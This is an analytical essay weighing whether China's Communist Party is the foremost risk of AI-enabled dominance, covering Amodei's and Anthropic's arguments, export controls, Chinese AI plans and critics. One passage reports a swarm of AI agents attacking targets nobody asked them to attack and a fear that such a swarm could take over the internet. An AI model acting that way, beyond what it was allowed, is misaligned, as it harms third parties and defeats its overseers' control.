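# The case that China's party-state is the foremost risk of AI-enabled global dominance

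## What the claim says and what it rests on

Many American national-security writers, and some heads of AI companies, hold that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is the actor most likely to use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to make its rule permanent at home and to dominate other countries. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, puts the CCP first among the actors who might use AI to seize power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) responds to the same worry by arguing mainly for tighter limits on China's access to chips. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes the most significant risks of Chinese AI to the party-state that builds and deploys it, and only some of them to the software itself. The US House Select Committee on the CCP asks whether the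 Party can achieve "durable leadership" in AI.

People who accept the claim do not always fear the same thing. Anthropic is mostly concerned with who leads in AI. CNAS would rather measure what Chinese systems can already do, arguing that a program able to run a cyberattack by itself endangers the United States whether or not an American program is better. Some critics reject the whole approach. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, compares Anthropic's position to religious dogma.

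### Three outcomes under one word

"Dominance" covers at least three outcomes, and an argument that establishes one may do little to support the others.

Entrenchment is the use of AI to make an existing government very hard to remove. A dictator needs police officers, censors and soldiers, who can tire, leak information, sympathise with a crowd or refuse an order. Amodei and Anthropic both argue that powerful AI could end this dependence. Software could read a country's messages and identify disaffected people before they organise, and armed drones could replace troops who might not fire. Chinese citizens would suffer most. This could happen even if China were not ahead of the United States and wanted nothing beyond its own borders.

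Regional dominance is the power to decide the main security questions of East Asia against American opposition. The obvious one is the status of Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that Beijing claims as its territory and that the United States arms. China could gain this power without having the world's strongest military, if its forces were strong enough in one place at a time when Washington judged the likely losses from fighting too great. Amodei describes something similar when he imagines a world of "autocratic spheres", in which several powers have powerful AI and none can overpower the rest. His worry in that passage, though, is repression inside each sphere, not who decides Taiwan's status.

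Global dominance is the power to impose one's will on all other major states without effective resistance. A state that even one nuclear-armed rival can still deter does not have it. Amodei uses a thought experiment, the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", to explain how AI could give a state this power. In it, millions of copies of an AI system, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, work at many times human speed. If one country's military owned all of them and nobody else had an equivalent, he argues, it is hard to see how other countries could defend themselves. If that country's rulers were also entrenched at home, the result would be a worldwide dictatorship with no outside power left to challenge it.

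Writers also use "global dominance" to mean less than this. Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues (2026), in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2*, want to slow China's progress toward "global dominance", by which they mean Chinese control of most of the advanced industries that underpin national power. That might well leave the United States weaker, as they argue, but a country can buy its batteries from a rival and still refuse the rival's demands. The darker of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 includes a still milder outcome, in which cheap Chinese models and data centres spread through lower-cost markets and give CCP leaders significant influence there. Industrial strength and commercial influence may be steps toward dominance, but anyone who argues that they lead there has to explain the remaining steps.

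### The party-state and the technology

China is a party-state, meaning that Communist Party bodies direct the government, the courts, the army and, in part, companies. The Party has around a hundred million members and no legal rival for power. Its leader, General Secretary Xi Jinping, heads the Politburo, which has about two dozen senior officials, and its smaller Standing Committee, which decides the most important questions and had seven members after the last Party congress, in 2022. The government's cabinet, the State Council, issues the big development plans, while the ministries and a few other agencies write almost all the detailed rules on AI. Matt Sheehan charts the Party and government hierarchies in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* and concludes that real political power lies with the Party, which either sits above state bodies in the reporting chain or works through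 Party committees inside them. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, and the defence minister does not command the troops.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text or solves problems well. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. Developers often train them with the largest datasets and the most compute available, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) keeps for Congress. Compute is processing power, and it comes mostly from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. A developer needs compute to train a model and more of it whenever anybody uses the model. Users of a closed model send their requests to the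 developer's system, so the developer can refuse a request or block someone who misuses the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone can then download them, run them on private hardware and alter them, including by removing the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

Compute matters especially in this debate because a government can block its export. Ideas cross borders easily, and engineers fairly easily, but the best chips come from a few companies in the United States and allied countries, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Export controls rely on this concentration of suppliers. Since October 2022, American rules have required a licence to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and some allies have added their own limits.

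Washington has changed these rules often and in both directions. ST&R's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law summary, describes a tightening one year after the first rule that was meant to close loopholes in it. In December 2025 President Trump announced an easing that would let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, ship its H200 chip to China. Officials began to weigh such sales case by case on 15 January 2026, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules again by announcing a rule on "remote access", which BIS (2026) presented as a way to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced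 AI Chips* (2026) explains that these customers rent the computing power of chips that stay in another company's building. The new rule has applied since 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that data centres now need a licence to use controlled chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China.

Some people expect a lead in AI to grow by itself. Building a better model takes research, much of it programming and experiments. Once models can do that work, the developer with the best model and the most compute will tend to build the next one first, and can then use it to build the one after that. Amodei fears such a "runaway advantage", which could end in a decisive lead, one so large that rivals cannot offset the power it gives.

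### Six premises

The full claim, from the Party's intentions to its power over the world, needs six things to be true.

1. *The Party wants dominance abroad.* A ruling party might care only about regime security, that is, about staying in power against threats from inside and outside the country. Such a party could build the same censorship system and much the same army out of fear. The premise asks for more than that: an aim to decide matters for other states. China's published AI plans are the main test. The readiness of Chinese companies to give away their models is a second clue, because it bears on what Beijing is trying to keep for itself.

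2. *Its record shows that it would use AI to get it.* Supporters point to Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where state agencies run a dense surveillance system over the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. They point as well to Chinese cyber and influence operations in other countries. Xinjiang is a case of conduct at home, so the question it raises is how much anyone can infer from it about conduct abroad. The foreign operations test the premise more directly.

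3. *China can reach the frontier of AI or stay near it.* A good deal hangs on the word "near". A government that only wants to watch its own population might manage with models a year or two behind the best, whereas global dominance seems to require being well ahead, or at least that the leader makes no use of its lead. Hawks can doubt this premise. Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, told the House committee that China has "grand ambitions" to overtake the United States by 2030, and also that its ambitions outstrip its abilities. Three cases bear on the point: the AI chips of the Chinese company Huawei, with the compute shortage they are supposed to fill; the model developer DeepSeek and the ways around that shortage; and China's strength in electricity, factories, robots and researchers.

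4. *Someone in Beijing can direct the result.* Private companies build most of China's leading models, and several ministries and Party bodies have a say over them. For the Party to use AI as an instrument, some person or office must be able to take hold of the models, the chips and the engineers, give them a purpose, and find out whether subordinates are really carrying it out. The system must also do what its owners tell it, which is a separate worry about AI in any country. The test is the apparatus that decides on AI in Beijing, from Xi down to the agencies and firms.

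5. *Beijing could turn a lead into power over other states.* A model on a server coerces nobody. Somebody has to convert it into better weapons, access to foreign networks, faster industry or customers who cannot afford to leave, and has to do so before the other side catches up. The PLA's attempt to rebuild itself around AI is the military test, and the spread of Chinese open-weight models is the commercial one. After those comes the hardest case, the path from a Chinese lead to regional or global dominance, with nuclear weapons and American allies in the way. Supporters do not agree among themselves on how final a lead would be. Amodei worries about one that nobody can catch, while Anthropic's paper cautions against the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

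6. *All this holds more strongly of China than of any other actor.* The other candidates include the American government, other states with large data centres, the AI companies themselves, terrorists, and AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. Amodei's published ranking of the dangers is the test case here.

Some of the three outcomes require far more of these premises than others. Entrenchment requires AI that is good enough and somebody in Beijing who can direct it. Regional dominance also requires an aim beyond China's borders and an army that can use the technology, but not a decisive lead over the whole world. Global dominance requires the first five premises together, in their strongest form. A reader who gives each of the five an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a chance of about 33 per cent. At 60 per cent each, the combined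 chance is below 8 per cent.

A low estimate of the CCP's chance of success would not by itself refute the claim, because the sixth premise compares the CCP with other actors. The CCP could still be the foremost danger if every other actor's chance were smaller, and it could come second even with a fairly good chance. Testing the premise therefore requires evidence about other actors as well as China.

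## Dario Amodei's and Anthropic's ranking of the dangers

The sixth premise requires comparing the CCP with everyone else who might misuse AI. Amodei makes such a comparison in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He sorts the dangers of powerful AI into five kinds: AI systems that act on goals of their own, small groups that use AI to cause mass destruction, strong actors that use it to seize more power, economic disruption, and the side effects of very fast change. He ranks actors only for the third danger, the seizure of power. He puts the CCP ahead of other governments and of companies, but does not say whether it is more dangerous than an AI system that nobody controls.

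Amodei deliberately leaves terrorists off his list of actors who might seize power. Seizing power takes enough strength to overcome everyone else, so he focuses on actors who are already strong or close to the technology. His concern about the many weak actors is destruction, because a small group can release a pathogen that a whole country struggles to stop.

### How three criteria put the CCP first

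Amodei worries about actors who have the most access to AI, who start with the most political power, "or who have an existing history of repression". He does not weight these criteria, and the "or" means that an actor need not meet all three. From most to least severe, he ranks the dangers as the CCP, democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies.

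Amodei ranks the CCP first, arguing that no country but China combines so much skill in AI with an autocratic government and the machinery of mass surveillance. China is second only to the United States in AI and is, in his judgement, the country most likely to overtake it. The CCP already governs without rivals and runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs. He also mentions propaganda through TikTok, though more cautiously, as something the CCP "is believed to" do.

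Democracies rank second, although one of them, the United States, leads in AI. They rank below the CCP because they have legal safeguards, such as the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the army as a police force. Amodei fears that AI could weaken these safeguards because it takes so few people to operate, and he thinks that some democracies are already letting them erode.

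The third group is governments that host large data centres but have no frontier AI developers. Such a government could seize the data centres and run other developers' models in them, but it could not build better models. Amodei says that most of these states are less repressive than China, and that North Korea, which is more repressive, has no significant AI industry.

Amodei ranks AI companies last, and admits that the subject is awkward for the head of one to discuss. They train the best models and know the most about using them, and some reach hundreds of millions of people. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal. They would rank at or near the top on access to AI alone, so their low rank shows how heavily he weighs the other two criteria.

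### The lead Anthropic wants

Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028* bases its policy argument on the same judgement, singling out the CCP as the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism". China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, talented laboratories working at the frontier, and Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. State agencies already use AI to censor speech, police ethnic minorities and hack foreign governments and companies, and exports of Chinese surveillance technology help autocrats elsewhere. Of these activities, only the hacking and the exports directly affect other countries.

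Anthropic then describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls and made it much harder for Chinese developers to train on the outputs of American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so when an American company makes a large advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The world economy runs on American AI, Chinese firms sell mainly to a few autocracies, and Washington has leverage to bargain with Beijing over safety and trade. In the bad one, Washington has not acted and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Beijing deploys them in its economy and military faster than its rivals deploy theirs, and PLA hackers have access to important infrastructure in most countries.

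In its summary of the bad scenario, Anthropic warns of Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but the detailed version is milder. American models are still slightly better, and China gains by using weaker ones more widely. Anthropic considers even near-parity bad enough. The lead of 12 to 24 months is a policy target, well above the gap of "at least several months" that Anthropic thought existed when it wrote.

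Anthropic wants the larger gap partly to give democracies time to set rules for the technology. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments afraid to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers publish little about safety, and that only 3 of 13 leading laboratories had released any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

In January Amodei had called the lead a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully. By September 2026 he wanted to use that buffer to slow the development of more capable models. He proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over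 the internet. The first step of his plan is to have outside evaluators work inside each company, and the second is coordination among companies in democracies. The third step involves authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

The plan allows democracies to slow down only by as much as they lead, a condition that Stefan Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticises in *The Race to What?*. If they slowed down more than that, projects associated with the CCP could pull ahead. Amodei expects those projects to risk losing control of their systems and, if they keep control, to be able to dominate democracies militarily. This connects the CCP to loss of control, a danger that his ranking leaves out. The more he fears uncontrolled AI, the more time he wants for safety work, and the larger the lead over China he needs.

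President Trump used the fear of China against Amodei. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Trump rejected calls for his administration to slow AI down, arguing in part that this could let China eclipse the United States.

### The American history of the argument

Others made the claim before Amodei and Anthropic did. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, gave an early official version in its 2021 final report. It warned that China could overtake the United States as the leading power in AI within a decade, and it advised Washington to stay at least two generations ahead in chips. The commission was mainly concerned about China as a rival with stronger weapons, intelligence services and industries.

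In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He warns that authoritarian rulers could use it for "world conquest" and for total control at home. He also argues that each month of lead matters, because a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution. Anthropic later made much of the same case, including the idea that a lead improves safety.

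In a November 2024 recommendation to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body, called for a programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at every mental task. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. One former researcher had already forecast such a programme.

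In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, emphasized China's motives in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He said that the CCP rejects coexistence and seeks "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies and supply chains. He cited China's "dual circulation" policy, which he reads as a plan to free China from foreign inputs while making other countries depend on Chinese products. He also quoted Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in AI and to seize the initiative. Xi's words show that he intends to catch up, but not what he would do afterwards. Control of supply chains would also not by itself amount to global dominance.

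Amodei's essay came a month later and added the ranking. By then the argument had a wide following. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that zero-sum, winner-takes-all thinking has "seized Washington", including most think tanks, and warns that this thinking raises the risk of a war over Taiwan.

### Does autocratic mean aggressive?

None of Amodei's three criteria measures how a government treats other countries. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in the American magazine Current Affairs, criticises this omission. Autocracy, it argues, describes how a state treats its own people, and Amodei himself concedes that Chinese citizens would suffer most from the CCP's use of AI. It argues that foreigners should ask whether a state is aggressive. By that test it considers the United States far more dangerous, citing the Vietnam War, the overthrow of foreign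 governments, the wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and, recently, the seizure of Venezuela's president. It also faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state arms for defence and its rival, seeing preparations for attack, arms too.

The logical point is right, but the magazine's comparison of records is lopsided because it omits China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam and its military pressure on Taiwan. Any such comparison is also limited by the fact that the United States has had the stronger armed forces throughout, so China's restraint may be a poor guide to what Beijing would do if it had the advantage.

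Autocracy also affects how a decisive lead in AI could be used. American voters, courts and legislators have some chance of removing a president who abuses such a lead. Chinese citizens have no comparable means of removing the Party, and might never get one if it used AI to entrench itself. That makes a Chinese victory worse but doesn't make the Party more likely to seek one, so anyone arguing that it is more likely to do so needs evidence about its aims.

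Current Affairs also accuses Amodei, unfairly, of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. He puts democracies second on his list and compares them to an immune system that can turn on the body it protects. He says they should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and he wants a hard line against mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

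In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei turns this into proposals for American law. Courts and legislators, as well as commanders, would oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps with an off switch controlled by a legal panel. The law would bar the government from using these weapons against Americans and close the gap that lets agencies buy personal data in bulk from private companies. Anyone facing adverse action by the government would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's own.

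He would also organise democracies into a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. It could later admit less naturally aligned states that accept its rules against repression. These limits would protect Americans from the US government much better than they would protect Venezuelans. Amodei has no comparable proposal on American force abroad, which is the magazine's central complaint.

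### A false choice and a moving deadline

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, devotes an issue of his newsletter ChinAI to the assumptions behind Anthropic's two scenarios. He first points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, but in May 2026 Anthropic was writing about 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says he has heard the whole time that AGI is two years away.

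On these dates, the forecast slipped by one to two years in sixteen months, so powerful AI came hardly any closer. Amodei had acknowledged in January 2026 that it might be "considerably further out", but a forecast that has moved later is weak support for a policy justified mainly by the claim that time is short. The counterargument is that progress has since sped up. A reader commented on Ding's newsletter that Ding hardly considers AI that improves itself, and by September Amodei was reporting that such improvement had begun across the industry.

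How much the chip controls can achieve depends on when powerful AI arrives. Ding thinks AI's main effects on national power may take ten years or more to arrive, since earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Over that period, the controls could do harm by pushing China to build its own advanced chip industry. Amodei says he would refuse to sell chips even on a much longer timeline, because Beijing is determined to build that industry anyway and sales would only help it in the meantime. But he also says denying chips can delay China by a few years at most. That delay covers the period he cares about if powerful AI arrives in 2028, but by 2040 China could have its own chips, and the lead would have to come from something else.

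Ding's other main objection is that two scenarios are too few. Anthropic says the competition has four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability through the economic upheaval. Even if each front had only two possible winners, there would be sixteen possible results. Anthropic presents its two scenarios as illustrations, but its case for urgency depends on the bad one following if Washington fails to act.

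The line between American and Chinese AI systems is also less clear than the scenarios suggest. Ding points out that Perplexity, an American company, lets subscribers use a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and that it earlier offered a DeepSeek model it had retrained to remove censorship. He also doubts that near-parity would spread repression around the world. He compares this fear to the earlier expectation that the internet would make countries democratic, and thinks both wrongly assume that technology decides how a country is governed.

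Bauschard questions what it means to "lead" in AI. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more factories, and neither advantage shows what either country could do to the other in a war. Anthropic partly addresses this by distinguishing several fronts, but the 12 to 24 months apply only to the first, the intelligence of models. Bauschard also says that Amodei fears AI escaping human control but assumes AI will obey when he discusses China. This criticism is too strong, since the passage Bauschard quotes begins with the risk that Chinese projects fail to control their systems.

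### Anthropic's interest in the answer

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, whose models are often cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily, a state-run newspaper, called the September proposal an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance" and to keep investors interested in American AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering". Beijing has an interest in saying so, but critics elsewhere make similar charges. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* mentions accusations that the company stokes fear to limit competition, and notes its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Ding adds that many of those best placed to criticise the 2028 paper now work for Anthropic or hope to.

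Anthropic answers that its position costs it money. In September 2025 it stopped serving businesses anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by companies based in China or other restricted regions, and Chhabra told the senators that this put national security ahead of near-term profit. He also asked Congress and the administration to consider imposing such limits on the whole American industry, which would remove any advantage rivals gain by continuing to serve those customers. Anthropic can have given up revenue and still benefit from the laws it wants. That interest is a good reason to check the facts behind its ranking against sources that do not sell AI, though it does not make the ranking wrong.

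### Changing the weights

Amodei does not give weights for his three criteria, so the scores below can be used to test how much the order depends on them. The scores are out of ten and are illustrative, not Amodei's own, but they follow his descriptions as closely as numbers can. The United States stands for the democracies. The fifth column weights the criteria equally. The last column gives present capability much more weight than past repression, with 60 per cent for access to AI, 30 per cent for political power and 10 per cent for repression.

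| Actor | Access to AI | Political power | History of repression | Equal weights | Capability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| US government | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| Non-democracies with large data centres | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| AI companies | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 6.7 |

Weighting the criteria equally gives Amodei's order. Giving capability the most weight ranks the American government as a slightly greater danger than the CCP, and the AI companies as a greater danger than states that only host data centres.

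The CCP scores seven for access because Chinese models trail the leading ones by months. A score based on chips would be lower, because Anthropic cites an estimate that, under tighter controls, the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the CCP scored three for access, it would still rank first, at 7.0, with all criteria weighted equally. If capability is weighted most heavily, it would fall to third, at 5.4, behind the companies.

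The American government, though democratic, has considerable power over the companies that own the best models. This counts against the objection that it should score less than nine because it does not own the models itself. In June 2026 the White House banned foreign use of Anthropic's latest models, including by the company's own non-citizen employees, and Anthropic withdrew them from consumers. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sympathisers saw the ban as revenge for the limits the company had placed on military use of its models, while critics said that it was getting the government intervention it had asked for.

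The right weights depend on the outcome in question. For entrenchment, a history of repression is strong evidence, since it shows a government already doing by hand what AI would let it do more easily. For global dominance, capability and existing power should count for more, and so should an actor's aims abroad, which Amodei leaves out. If aims abroad were a fourth criterion and all four counted equally, a reader who agrees with Current Affairs and scores the United States nine and China three on those aims would get a total of 7.3 for the United States and 7.0 for the CCP. A reader who believes Chhabra and reverses those two scores would get 8.5 for the CCP and 5.8 for the United States.

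## What China's AI plans say the Party wants

Whether the CCP deserves a three or a nine for its aims abroad depends partly on what its leaders have said they want from AI. Since 2017 they have made many statements about this, in national plans, speeches to the Politburo and, in September 2026, an article by the minister of state security. Almost all of these statements come from texts the Party chose to publish, so they reflect both what leaders want and what they want officials, investors and foreigners to believe.

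A State Council plan is more a signal than a law. Provinces and cities compete to carry it out with subsidies and research parks, and private investors tend to follow. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, the year of the first national AI plan. The plan came out in July, so it is unlikely to have caused the whole increase.

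### From the 2017 plan to Chen Yixin's article

The opening lines of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) call for China to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and make a major breakthrough in basic theory by 2025. By 2030, its theory, technology and applications should generally lead the world, according to the summary in China Justice Observer's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017). The State Council also set output targets for the core AI industry. ChinAI Archive's *The Plan* lists 150 billion yuan for 2020 and 400 billion for 2025, and Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) gives more than 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion) for 2030. The State Council also wanted AI to help keep order by detecting shifts in the public mood early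 enough for officials to react, an aim that closely fits entrenchment.

None of the three deadlines concerns power over other governments. Leading the world in a technology means being ahead of other countries, but the United States has the same aim for AI. An executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025 committed the country to enhancing "America's global AI dominance", and that phrase does not show a plan to rule other countries either.

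Xi discussed AI in October 2018 at a Politburo study session, where an expert lectures the leadership and Xi then tells officials what he expects of them. The public sees only a summary from Xinhua, the state news agency. In the passages translated in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), Xi called AI a "key strategic lever" for taking the initiative in global technological competition and urged scientists to move into the field's unexplored areas.

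His second session on AI came in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the American frontier. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* includes an English version of the official report. Xi admitted weaknesses in basic theory and core technology. He wanted China to concentrate resources on advanced chips and basic software, so that its AI would run on systems under its own control. He wanted companies to lead the work and keep it focused on applications. He also warned of "unprecedented risks" and said that AI could be a public good for all humanity. Chhabra quoted this speech to senators as a sign of the Party's ambition, but it is at least as plausible that Xi was worried and wanted to stop depending on American suppliers.

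In August 2025 the State Council turned the emphasis on applications into targets with its "AI+" plan. Smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) should reach an adoption rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage, with an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". The plan covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation (Cowhig 2026, *2026*). Governance includes public safety and control of the internet. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei 2026) describes the 2030 target as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy. This overstates the target, because a phone with an AI assistant counts towards it. None of the plan's numerical targets measures how capable a model is.

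AI gained further prominence in China's 15th five-year plan, adopted in March 2026. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI, five times as many as in the previous plan, and notes a full chapter on computing power. China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* outlines a commentary that ranks political security, the Party's term for the safety of its own rule, above every other kind and lists AI among ten newly designated fields of security.

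Xi addressed a foreign audience at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he called for open-source development, AI that always stays under human control, and a larger role for the United Nations. He objected to "overstretching" national security, evidently referring to American chip controls. He also announced that a World AI Cooperation Organization had been established in Shanghai, and promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years. These offers could win Beijing customers and votes on technical standards without giving it command over anyone. He valued the "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more, which is about the 2017 plan's output target for 2030, though he may have counted different firms.

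Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote mainly for officials at home. His article appeared on 13 September 2026 in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* lists its six risks. Political security came first. He wrote that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk, threatening China's political system and ideology. Cyberattacks came second. The longer Chinese text in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) has him naming two American models under this heading, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The other four risks were espionage and leaks, foreign control of key technology, strain on law and public administration, and a change in the nature of war.

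Chen's proposed remedies were firmer Party leadership, a platform to monitor AI risks, new laws and more research on chips and software, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) and Lianhe Zaobao. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls his article one of the clearest accounts of how China assesses the dangers of AI. Five of the six risks he lists come wholly or partly from foreigners. A security minister's job is to look for foreign threats, so the list is weaker evidence of the whole leadership's views than Xi's speeches are, but it is hard to imagine Chen publishing it against Xi's wishes.

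### Does Beijing want AGI?

Amodei's fear of a runaway advantage depends on Beijing trying to build AGI or something close to it. A government that wanted AI only for factories, phones and police stations would have much less reason to race.

Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that AGI has moved from an implicit aim to an explicit one since 2017. He first finds it in the 2017 plan, which lists research on models and theory for "general" AI. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with core human mental abilities. In 2023 the city adopted measures that included a search for "new paths toward AGI", and Anhui, Inner Mongolia and Shanghai started competitions or programmes of their own. He considers the AI+ plan the point at which AGI became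 part of national planning. He sees spreading AI through the economy and doing frontier research as parts of one strategy, because wide use brings in money and political support while the research gives China a general intelligence of its own.

RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), published three months earlier, describes the policy differently. It says that Chinese leaders want economic growth and military capability from AI, and that discussion in Beijing is "less abstract" than Washington's talk of a race to AGI. Several of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 session agree. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thinks Beijing believes it can win by adopting AI faster, and sees no sign that the state is putting its main resources into chosen AGI champions. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noticed that the official report didn't mention language models, agents, AGI or superintelligence.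 The session's lecturer specialized in computer vision, an older branch of the field. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute takes a middle position, that officials tacitly support AGI as long as it is useful and reasonably safe.

Much of the disagreement is over how to translate the Chinese term 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence" and the first two mean "general", in the sense of usable for many purposes. The term can therefore mean AGI, or just general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that drafts letters and also writes code. Some Chinese scholars plainly use it to mean AGI. The introduction to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University collection on Chinese and American AI, uses the term for the subject of an essay whose title contains the English letters "AGI".

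Only context can settle the term's meaning in an official document, and Johnson's own examples point both ways. The institute in Beijing must mean AGI, since it wants human-like minds. But the industry ministry told its units at a June 2025 meeting to plan for "general large models" alongside "industry-specific" ones, so "general" there means not built for a single industry such as steel. Johnson nevertheless concludes from that meeting that AGI had entered the core of national industrial strategy. He is also inconsistent about 2017. He quotes that year's plan using all six characters of the term, but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it.

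In April 2023, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") and to guard against the risks. It may well have had systems like ChatGPT in mind, which OpenAI had released five months earlier.

Xi's April 2025 speech raises a similar difficulty. Johnson translates one eight-character phrase first as an order to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and later as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". Geopolitechs translates it as "seize opportunities and gain an advantage". No character in the phrase means "decisive", so a reader who sees only Johnson's first version might think Xi had endorsed the idea of a decisive lead.

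The texts of the plans support RAND's reading more than Johnson's. The central plans set numerical targets for industrial output and adoption, but none for general intelligence. Johnson is right, though, that the Chinese state funds AGI research and that a government can spread AI widely while also pursuing the frontier. Events since 2025 have also strengthened his case. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026), Beijing was alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, which finds security flaws automatically, and pressed Chinese companies to match it. One of them, Z.AI, said in August that it had. Its co-founder had told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself.

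China's government wants frontier capability, even if its planners describe the goal differently, because it is pressing companies to match the most dangerous American model. Z.AI's project is a company's plan rather than the state's, however, and Chinese engineers told the Journal that they still trail American labs by months or more.

### Displacing the United States or staying in power

The Party could want the best AI so that it can lead the world or so that it can feel secure in its rule at home. The AI plans are too short and technical to show which motive it has, so the argument depends on what Chinese leaders have said and done in foreign policy as a whole.

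The best-known case that the Party has large aims is Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021). Doshi, who later worked on China policy in President Biden's National Security Council, collected leaders' speeches, Party congress reports, memoirs and other authoritative documents, giving the most weight to texts in which leaders instruct their own officials. He then checked these texts against China's military, economic and diplomatic conduct, looking for shifts that came at the same time in all three.

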